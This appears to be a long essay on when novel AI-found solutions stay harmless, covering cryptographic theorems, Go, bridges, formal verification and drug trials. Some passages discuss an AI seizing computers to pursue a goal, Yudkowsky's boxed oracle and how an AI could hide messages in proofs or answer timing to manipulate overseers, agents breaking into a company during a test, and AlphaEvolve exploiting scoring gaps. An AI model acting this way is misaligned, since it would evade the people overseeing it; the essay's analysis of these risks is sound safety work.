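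The way an AI proves a theorem can matter a great deal after publication, even if it made no difference during the search. For example, one proof that 91 is not prime uses a theorem of Fermat's, which implies that if an odd number N is prime, dividing 2<sup>N−1</sup> by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. This proof doesn't reveal what 91 is divisible by, unlike the proof that 7 × 13 = 91.

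A kernel would accept either proof. If the number were the public part of somebody's 2048-bit RSA key, a laptop could carry out the first proof in a fraction of a second, and a thief would learn nothing new from it. The second would reveal the private key. Isolation can therefore last through an AI's search for a proof but end when someone publishes it, because which of the two valid proofs they publish can affect other people. A reviewer who approves only the theorem's statement would miss this difference.

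### Results that other results lean on

A theorem can also affect people by removing a reason to believe something else. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis their time must still grow at least as fast as 2<sup>δn</sup>, for some fixed number δ above zero.

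In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by its AI. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm came from an internal Claude model working without human input. The title means that the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers found simpler proofs within days. A stronger version of the hypothesis was also refuted, but the more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open.

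Computer scientists had used both hypotheses to argue that other problems are hard. One such problem is computing the edit distance between two words, which is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. The textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps for two words of n letters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a method taking n<sup>1.9</sup> steps would refute the strong hypothesis, and many people took this as evidence that no such method exists. Their theorem is still correct, but it no longer counts as evidence, because the strong hypothesis is false, though there may still be no faster method.

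Nobody is hurt if edit distance turns out to be easier to compute than expected. Losing the same kind of evidence that a problem is hard would matter more to someone who had chosen a security system because breaking it seemed to require refuting the hypothesis.

Most theorems have no use of this kind. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably give code-breakers very little, because anyone whose algorithm needs the hypothesis can already assume it. Fermat's Last Theorem has been known to be true since the 1990s, so a computer-checked proof of it doesn't affect anyone's encryption. A practical test before releasing a result is to ask who relies on its being false, or on nobody knowing how to do what it describes. For example, almost everyone who banks online relies on nobody knowing how to factor large numbers quickly.

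### How Go players changed

AlphaGo's moves had no use outside Go, but people studied them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have played. They rated the human's decision higher when the gap between the two was smaller. The comparison used 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each move.

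Professionals began making significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. They also played novel moves, ones absent from earlier records, more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the study's results, but players now had much stronger programs to learn from. A program rated the decisions, so players who copied programs would score well. Its ratings measure strength fairly where it judges positions correctly, but programs have blind spots, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

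The rise of AI also affected Lee Sedol, who retired from professional play in November 2019. He told South Korea's Yonhap News Agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was talking about how strong the programs were, which has little to do with move 37. A program that had beaten everyone with orthodox moves would probably have discouraged him just as much.

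Isolation is a comparison between strategies, so Lee's retirement is poor evidence that AlphaGo's *choice of moves* harmed anyone. Someone deciding whether to build such a program at all should still consider his retirement. The changes in how other professionals play, however, depend on which moves the programs chose. These effects outside the match are a small failure of isolation, but players adopted the new moves voluntarily and mostly seem to have benefited.

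### A harmless question and a dangerous solver

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to make more powerful computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the hypothesis. It turns the Solar System, including the atoms of the people who wanted to know the answer, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

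The AI doesn't need to dislike anyone for this to happen. Suppose it scores 1 if it settles the question and 0 if it doesn't, and it has a 90% chance of success with one data centre and a 95% chance with two. Seizing a second data centre, if it can, would raise its average score by 0.05. Seizing a third might add only 0.01, but the AI would still score higher, because the score doesn't count the owner's loss.

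An AI might not stop after it finds a proof. Bostrom points out that a sensible AI is never completely certain that it has reached its goal. It might have misread the proof, or the checker might have a bug, so an AI that cares only about that goal can always use another computer to check again.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns only numbers, but a program trying to prove it runs on a physical machine, and with network access it could affect things outside the proof. As in real-world chess, the subject of a task does not limit the actions available to whoever carries it out. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into another company were supposed to be taking a test.

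Claude has now helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without anything like the resources that the AI seizes in the thought experiment. This shows that an AI can solve a very hard problem without seizing them. But the proof was not Claude's only goal. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The computers available to them were also enough. An AI has the strongest reason to take more when it is stuck, so this success is little evidence of what the same system would do with a problem it couldn't solve. A proper test, which nobody should run, would need an AI that cared only about the answer, had a way to seize computers, and faced a problem too hard for the ones it had.

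### Yudkowsky's oracle

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about how far people could restrict such a machine, in which Alice proposes safeguards and Bob looks for ways around them. Alice starts with an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Bob asks what happens if something goes wrong and it develops other goals. Alice puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves, so Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware.

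Bob then points out that the AI could manipulate the person who reads its answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits and fixes their timing. But she wants to use those bits to find out which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals would recommend whichever policy suited it.

In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance. The AI outputs a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard axioms of set theory, and a verifier checks it. The verifier outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says the system is now useless.

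An AI that can freely choose k bits can send any of 2<sup>k</sup> messages. Ten bits allow 1,024. A 125-character paragraph, at eight bits per character, has 1,000 bits and allows about 10<sup>301</sup> messages, most of them gibberish. An AI that understood its readers could search these for one that would make them do what it wanted, and it might succeed because there are so many.

Requiring a valid proof doesn't remove this freedom if people can read the proof. If it contains 100 places where two steps could come in either order, the AI can write it in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, about 10<sup>30</sup>, all of which a kernel would accept. A correct proof can therefore carry a message. In Alice's version, nobody sees the proof, and whether the theorem is true is already fixed. The AI can't prove a false theorem, so its only choice is whether to prove a true one or stay silent.

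The AI can still influence people by withholding answers. If they ask about 20 theorems that it could prove, it has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to choose which ones to answer, and it might use that choice to steer them towards a different line of research. People can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what they will ask and how they will respond to each result. If the AI can also choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments at which to reply, it can convey about ten more bits of information, so the verifier should announce every result at a set time.

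The argument also requires a sound verifier and a sealed box. A bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof would let the AI choose the answer. A one-bit output doesn't stop the AI from taking over other computers if its own has a network connection.

Even a perfect version protects people only from the AI's choices, not from harmful questions that other people ask. To break a 1024-bit RSA key, someone could ask whether its modulus has a prime factor below some limit, then raise or lower the limit depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so about 512 questions would reveal the smaller prime. The person asking would then have somebody else's private key, even though the AI had no choice about any of the answers.

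### Is it useless?

Bob complains that Alice wanted a machine that could protect the world from other powerful AIs, and a list of proved theorems doesn't do that. Alice replies that the machine could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that Yudkowsky's field would hardly benefit, because researchers there rarely know exactly which theorem they need. If they had had such a machine from the start, they might be a week or a month ahead. Letting the AI suggest theorems would help more, but would again give it a wide choice of messages.

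*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers 20 uses against this kind of pessimism, including unbreakable encryption, better computer chips and a chatbot that is provably helpful and honest. Commenters objected that people can't state most of these tasks as precise theorems, and the list's writer conceded that only two or three were practical in the near term. The imagined oracle translates informal questions into formal ones and writes a readable summary of each proof, so it has far more freedom than Alice's. The AI can also choose among all the chips that meet a specification if it is asked to find any one of them. Asking for the first one in a fixed order, such as alphabetically by design file, would remove that choice, if the AI could prove that no earlier design met the specification.

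Given the mathematics of 2026, "useless" seems too strong in the ordinary sense. Alice's own example was to ask whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and many mathematicians would have been delighted with a bare yes. A bare answer can also be enough for a practical decision. If engineers want to know whether their program can ever read memory it shouldn't, they need only the answer, provided they have stated the question correctly. If users of a cipher got a reliable yes to "can anyone break this with realistic resources?", they would know to replace it, and thieves would not learn how to attack it. Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar in December by announcing that weaknesses existed and keeping the methods secret.

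A single bit would have lost much of the year's value, though. People would have learned that 3-SAT has a faster algorithm but not what the algorithm is, and mathematicians would have had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to simplify or learn from. Bob's narrower complaint also still holds, since none of these theorems protects anyone from a badly designed AI. To ask Alice's machine for that protection, people would first have to write down in the language of set theory what they want to protect.

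## Engineering: where the model stops and the world continues

Engineers usually test a design on paper or on a computer before they build it. They calculate loads, run a simulation or prove that a program meets a specification. An AI could do this part of the work as freely as AlphaGo played Go, because a bridge that collapses in a simulator wastes only some electricity. But if people then build the bridge, it has to withstand real wind, which may affect it in ways the simulator left out.

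Load calculations, simulators and formal specifications are *models*, simplified descriptions that people can reason about exactly. Both conditions for harmless novelty hold while an AI searches inside a model, but they can both fail once somebody builds the result.

| | During the search | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Holds, since a failed design costs only computing time | Fails, since the choice of design can decide whether someone gets hurt |
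| Outcome-only value | Holds, since nobody cares about a simulated bridge beyond its test result | Usually fails, since people also care about noise, repairs and how much the bridge sways |
| Exact checker | Often available | Covers only the loads and effects in the model |

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a light and slender deck. In *The 30-year failure cycle*, Brady compares the bridge with the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Tacoma's span was 72 times as long as its deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the older bridge. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington.

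The investigators found that Moisseiff's design followed the accepted practice of the day, which treated wind as a steady sideways push. Yet the engineer Henry Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) gives the wind speed at the collapse as only 42 miles per hour. The pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so a 100-mile-per-hour storm would have pushed more than five times as hard.

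A simplified equation for the twisting of a bridge deck shows what such a calculation misses:

J·θ″ + (c − a)·θ′ + k·θ = load

Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. J measures how hard it is to set the deck turning, k is the deck's stiffness, and c is the friction that drains energy from any movement. The term a·θ′ is an extra force the wind exerts only because the deck is moving. For a deck like Tacoma's, a grows as the wind gets stronger.

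A static calculation assumes that the deck is at rest, so θ′ and θ″ are zero and the equation reduces to k·θ = load. This equation doesn't contain a, so solving it more precisely can't show the effect of a. In a light wind, a is smaller than c, so a twist dies away. Once a exceeds c, each swing is larger than the last. If each is 6% larger, the swings double in size every 12 cycles.

Earlier engineers had known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge in the 19th century, studied such failures and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to his own bridges. These worked so well that later designers came to think the stays were redundant. In the 1930s, several slender new bridges began to move in the wind. Engineers fitted extra cables to some, but they didn't understand the movement well enough to agree on where the cables should go.

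An AI told to minimise weight in a static model would probably have removed the stiffening trusses too, because in that model they only add weight. The engineers who rebuilt the Tacoma bridge put the trusses back. A familiar design can protect against an effect that nobody has included in the calculation, or that everybody has forgotten.

### How strong is the evidence from bridges?

In 1977 P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They picked out several famous bridges that fell although each used a well-established type of design. Brady and Petroski describe what went wrong:

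| Bridge | Year | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Cast-iron beams buckled sideways, and iron ties meant as a reserve added to the load |
| Tay, Britain | 1879 | The designer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force there may have been that night |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Parts under compression buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | The wind fed the deck's own movement |
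| Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Slight errors of shape and stresses left by welding made steel plates buckle |

Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, and that the accidents came from "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that had hardly mattered in early, small examples of the design became decisive as the bridges grew. Buckling is an easy example to calculate. A column made twice as long but no thicker can resist the same crushing force, but it bows sideways under a quarter of the load. A designer who considers only crushing can therefore lengthen the column several times without trouble before it buckles and the bridge collapses.

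This is good evidence that such failures happen, since investigators worked out a physical cause in each case, but poor evidence of how often they happen, because a list of collapses leaves out the bold designs that stood. The George Washington Bridge, for example, nearly doubled the previous record span and is still in use. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did to the people who had to interpret them.

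Some cases fit less well than others. Petroski points out that none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans went beyond the experience of engineers at the time. The head of the official inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained, so careless work may explain the accident better than a method used beyond its limits.

The study is best known for its weakest claim, that a major failure happens about every 30 years. The gaps between the dates in the table are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered this as a point for discussion, not as a serious finding. Petroski took it further and expected another failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. No completed bridge of this type suffered a catastrophic collapse, but the prediction left so much room for adjustment that it was hard to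 get wrong. Petroski instead counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed alarmingly but did not fall. He left out the fatal collapse of a Minneapolis highway bridge in 2007 because undersized steel plates had caused it.

The footbridges do support the idea of a forgotten factor, though. People push sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps, and designers had never needed to account for this. On these two light bridges, the deck's natural sideways frequency was close to that of walkers. When the deck moved a little, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The London bridge closed after three days. The Paris designers had tested theirs with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal such problems, but it still swayed on opening day.

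More computing power wouldn't necessarily have helped. A review of the engineer Joachim Scheer's book *Failed Bridges* (2010) quotes him as finding "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". In his view, designers usually either never considered what went wrong or took a risk that now looks reckless.

### What a search does with an imperfect model

Moisseiff compared a limited number of designs, but an AI can compare millions, which makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose that every candidate bridge can carry 100 tonnes, and that a simulator's estimates scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. On average, the highest estimate will be about 108 tonnes among ten designs and about 116 among a thousand. Since the designs are all equally strong, the larger search has only found one whose strength the simulator overestimates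 more. If the designs do differ in strength, the search will also find better ones, but part of the apparent gain will still be error.

In AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system behind what Hassabis called a "Move 37 moment", a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the high-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Anyone can check the new method, however strange its formulas look, by expanding them and comparing the result with the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices.

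AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips by removing unnecessary bits. Engineers could check that the new circuit gave the same answers as the old one, although this check doesn't cover heat or timing. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres had no such exact test. The rule did well in a simulator built from past workloads, but Google had to use it to learn that it recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

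The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems in 2025 and found that it exploited gaps in their scoring programs. For example, some problems call for a function that is never negative. If the scoring program tests this at only some points, the search can find a function that is negative between them.

A function can pass at every tested point and still fail between them. For example, let f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx), and let the evaluator test x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on through 1. The sine is zero at each of these points, so f is 0.1 and the function passes, but at x = 0.05, f is −0.9. Mathematicians can rule out such failures with a proof that covers the whole interval. An engineering simulator also divides a structure into small pieces and time into small steps. Even a proof that it computed its equations correctly would not show that they are the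 right equations for the wind.

### Software, where the gap is smallest

A program's surroundings are mostly engineered too. A processor follows a published list of instructions, so people can model it far more exactly than they can model the wind. For decades, the main obstacle to proving programs correct was the labour. Langley (2026) recounts in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers who verified seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program.

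Langley thinks AI can take over this labour because, in theory, only the existence of the proof matters once the statement is right. The proof then has outcome-only value. In practice, how the proof is written also matters, because people have to repair proofs when the program changes and a very complicated proof can use up a checker's memory.

The largest effort so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains the method:

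1. The researchers took 239 existing fuzz tests and restated what each one expects as a formal property of the compiled program, the machine code that actually runs.
2. The property was that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the property, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked it.

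A proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes, while fuzzing can only ever try a tiny fraction of them because their number has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

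Proving things about the machine code means that nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it, but people still have to trust the model of the machine. In this model, a single program runs in one thread, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, on a simulated version of Linux and a type of processor called RISC-V. OpenNET notes that the proofs leave out problems caused by multiple threads, code loaded from other files, and hardware faults. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in adjacent rows, an effect that processor instruction sets don't describe.

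Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. The same library compiled for x86 is different machine code, so the proof doesn't apply to it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for one complete x86 program under Linux and mentions that x86 is notably harder to model.

Claude also patched some of the libraries, and a patch needs more scrutiny than a proof. It doesn't matter how strange a proof is, but other programs will run the patched code and depend on what it does. A program that ignores its input and exits at once would satisfy the no-crash property but be useless. Nothing suggests that Claude wrote such a patch, but the proof doesn't cover whether a patched library still does its job, so somebody has to check that, for instance by running the library's ordinary tests. Anthropic is publishing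 the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with other parts of the work, and has invited outsiders to check them.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied a newer system, AlphaProof Code, to the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the system's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the count at about 6.5 million and notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole code library.

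### Two bugs outside the proof

A test in April 2026 shows where faults turn up in a verified program. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved its main functions correct in Lean. One theorem establishes that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, then had it attack the remaining code.

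Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours (105,823,818 runs) and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs.

The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so a total of 2<sup>64</sup> wraps round to 0. If a file's stated size is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum comes to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes but is ready to write far more into them. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

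The second was in the part of lean-zip that reads the header of a ZIP archive, about which the agents had proved nothing. The header of a tiny file can list a size of several billion gigabytes. Lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and crashes, whereas an ordinary unzip program first checks the listed size against the size of the file.

The proofs held for the code they covered, but fuzzing found faults in the software beneath it and in the unproved code alongside it. One night of fuzzing can't show that there are no others. SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces evidence that a program has run correctly, had a similar problem. Its makers announced in October 2025 that they were verifying its core components, and Gunton later described gaps outside the proofs, some of which nobody had known about at the time.

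Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the verified properties of software instead of calling it "formally verified". He also doubts that proofs can cover every part of a product. A theorem can express the exact rules of a database, but there is no formula for a good user interface, just as there is none for a comfortable car seat.

### When an AI writes the model as well

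If an AI also writes the model and the specification, a gap between them and the real world may go unnoticed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several examples in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but most of their cases come from other people's research.

In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the method Etcd is based on, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. The leading AI models tested almost always wrote grammatical formal models, but these scored only about 46% on agreement with the real programs. A proof about a model that doesn't match the program could be correct and still not apply to the program.

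In another example, an AI had to formalise a deliberately false statement: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 45, since 3<sup>x+2</sup> is 9 times 3<sup>x</sup>. The AI wrote the statement so that x had to be a natural number. No natural number gives 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A safety proof can go wrong in the same way if it assumes conditions that never occur together, because the theorem is then true but provides no protection in practice.

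Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic did this for a program that runs a subset of the Python language. Its results matched the standard version's on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs. The remaining disagreements, up to about 850, were known special cases. Bridge designers have no equivalent test, because they can't build millions of random bridges and expose them to wind.

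### Can anyone prove that a machine in the world is safe?

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to physical machines. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that this is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The paper points out that no AI, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People also don't have to trust or understand the AI, because they can demand a proof with every action and check it with little computation.

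One plan depends on hardware that will not operate without a proof of safety. For example, a terrorist might use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design program would release only designs that were provably safe for humans. The computer chips would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesis machine would not start, and the drones would not take off.

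*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a related framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

Critics object that a proof is about symbols and cannot establish that the symbols match the world. They point to NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the design of a computer that helped it land, but the tool did not cover a broken transistor or the physical process of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate programming faults make up about 20% of the risk. Removing them would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

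Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder, since it would require a model of what the sequence does in a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show its effects.

Even an ordinary lock is harder to specify than it looks. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years, the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been true, but it would not have stopped anyone from guessing the code.

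Defenders of the approach have several replies. Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a perfect model. Theirs is supposed to allow for uncertainty, including the kind that people can't put a probability on, and the result may be a bound on the risk rather than a promise of zero. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that models are inexact. It is less helpful if the model leaves something out altogether. Let ε be the largest chance of harm that a proof allows when the model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

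chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a better proof that cuts ε to one in a billion barely changes it. People have to estimate δ from experience with similar models, which may be scarce for a novel design. The engineers who approved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, would presumably have estimated a very low δ.

People can also build machines to be easy to reason about. Chip designers already do some of this by proving that individual arithmetic units are correct, but they still rely heavily on simulation for a complete chip. Simplicity helps most when it removes a physical route to harm. For example, people don't need a detailed model of the weather to be sure that a drone without a motor can't take off.

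Defenders also expect AI to make the coming years unlike the past by producing more dangerous opponents and much better mathematics. They have been right about the mathematics. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, while Claude's proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks, though they establish a much simpler property. But faster proofs reduce ε, and the critics' main objection is about δ. More dangerous opponents may well increase δ, since they will search for whatever the model leaves out, as attackers searched for KataGo's blind spots.

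Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk defending the idea, Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact specification, so the example doesn't address the problem of modelling the world. Tegmark also suggests banning AGI that lacks at least numerical safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug regulators get their numbers from trials that start with a few people and expand in stages, not from a theorem about the human body.

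## Medicine: what a treatment changes besides its target

Doctors only partly understand the human body, which nobody designed, whereas engineers choose the parts of a bridge and know how they fit together. A novel strategy is harmless when its effects are isolated and only the outcome matters, and both conditions usually fail when treating a patient.

Isolation fails because blood carries most drugs through the whole body, so a pill for scarred lungs also reaches the liver and gut. Drawing the boundary around the whole patient doesn't completely isolate the treatment either, since an antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria that infect other people. Outcome-only value also fails, because patients care about a great deal besides being cured. Suppose two treatments each cure 80% of patients within six months, but one causes severe nausea the whole time. A program that counts only cures will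 rate them equally, even though patients would prefer the one that doesn't cause nausea.

Medicine also lacks the features that make games convenient. Doctors use many drugs without fully knowing how they work. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so doctors often rely on a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the real goal, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Doctors also can't return a patient to the starting state and try something else. Researchers never see how the same person would have done on the other treatment, so they have to compare groups.

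### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats with drugs seemed reasonable. Encainide and flecainide suppressed them well. US regulators had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that early safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

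The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. The trial record on Veeva and a recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, describe the design:

1. The researchers enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor.
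2. They gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the beats. Only patients who responded went on to the next step.
3. They assigned these patients at random to a drug or to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.
4. They counted the deaths in each group.

Because of the second step, suppression had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison. If fewer extra beats had meant fewer deaths, the patients on the drugs should have done better. The final analysis, which Journal Watch summarises, followed them for an average of ten months:

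| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The risk ratio is 2.4 (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 3.7). Reviews often give 2.5, which appears to come from the first announcement in 1989, when the count covered slightly fewer patients. For every 21 people who took one of the drugs, about one died who would have lived on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. They went on testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too because of excess deaths.

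If the domain is the pattern of extra heartbeats, the isolation condition failed, because the drugs also changed the chance of a fatal rhythm, which mattered far more. If the domain is instead the whole patient, the condition that failed was outcome-only value, because doctors had been measuring only a proxy for survival. The monitors were accurate in both cases, since the extra beats had become rarer.

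Doctors treating patients one at a time could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. A doctor with 20 such patients, all already at risk, would expect between one and two deaths in ten months instead of about one. Non-fatal rhythm disturbances gave no warning either, because they were about equally common in both groups. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety, describes CAST as both disappointing and hugely influential, and describes such trials as valuable because they measure what happens to patients rather than a proxy.

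The final report described the mechanism as unknown. Both drugs block sodium channels, which heart cells use to pass on the electrical signal for each beat. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scars and poor blood supply left by the heart attacks. One plausible explanation is that the drugs slowed the signal enough for it to circle a scar and trigger another heartbeat.

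That review also argues that doctors applied the result too broadly. Most patients had joined the trial soon after a heart attack, and only a minority had undergone a procedure to restore blood flow, which is much more common now. Guidelines later advised against flecainide for people with many other kinds of heart disease, even though CAST had not studied them. Some of these people may have missed out on a useful drug, so the trial doesn't justify every restriction that followed it.

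### Judging a treatment rule from old records

AlphaGo could learn from millions of games against itself, but researchers can't let an AI try out millions of treatments on patients, so they train it on hospital records instead. The AI learns a *policy*, a rule that recommends an action for each state a patient might be in. The researchers then use other records to estimate how patients would have done under the policy, although doctors chose all the treatments in those records.

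A common method is *importance weighting*, which counts a patient more heavily if the policy would have been likelier than the doctors to choose the treatment that the patient received. Let b(a | s) be the probability that doctors choose action a for a patient in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy does. A patient who went through T decisions gets the weight

w = π(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) / b(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × … × π(a<sub>T</sub> | s<sub>T</sub>) / b(a<sub>T</sub> | s<sub>T</sub>).

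If G is the patient's result, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death, the estimated average result under the policy is

Σ wG / Σ w,

where both sums run over all the patients.

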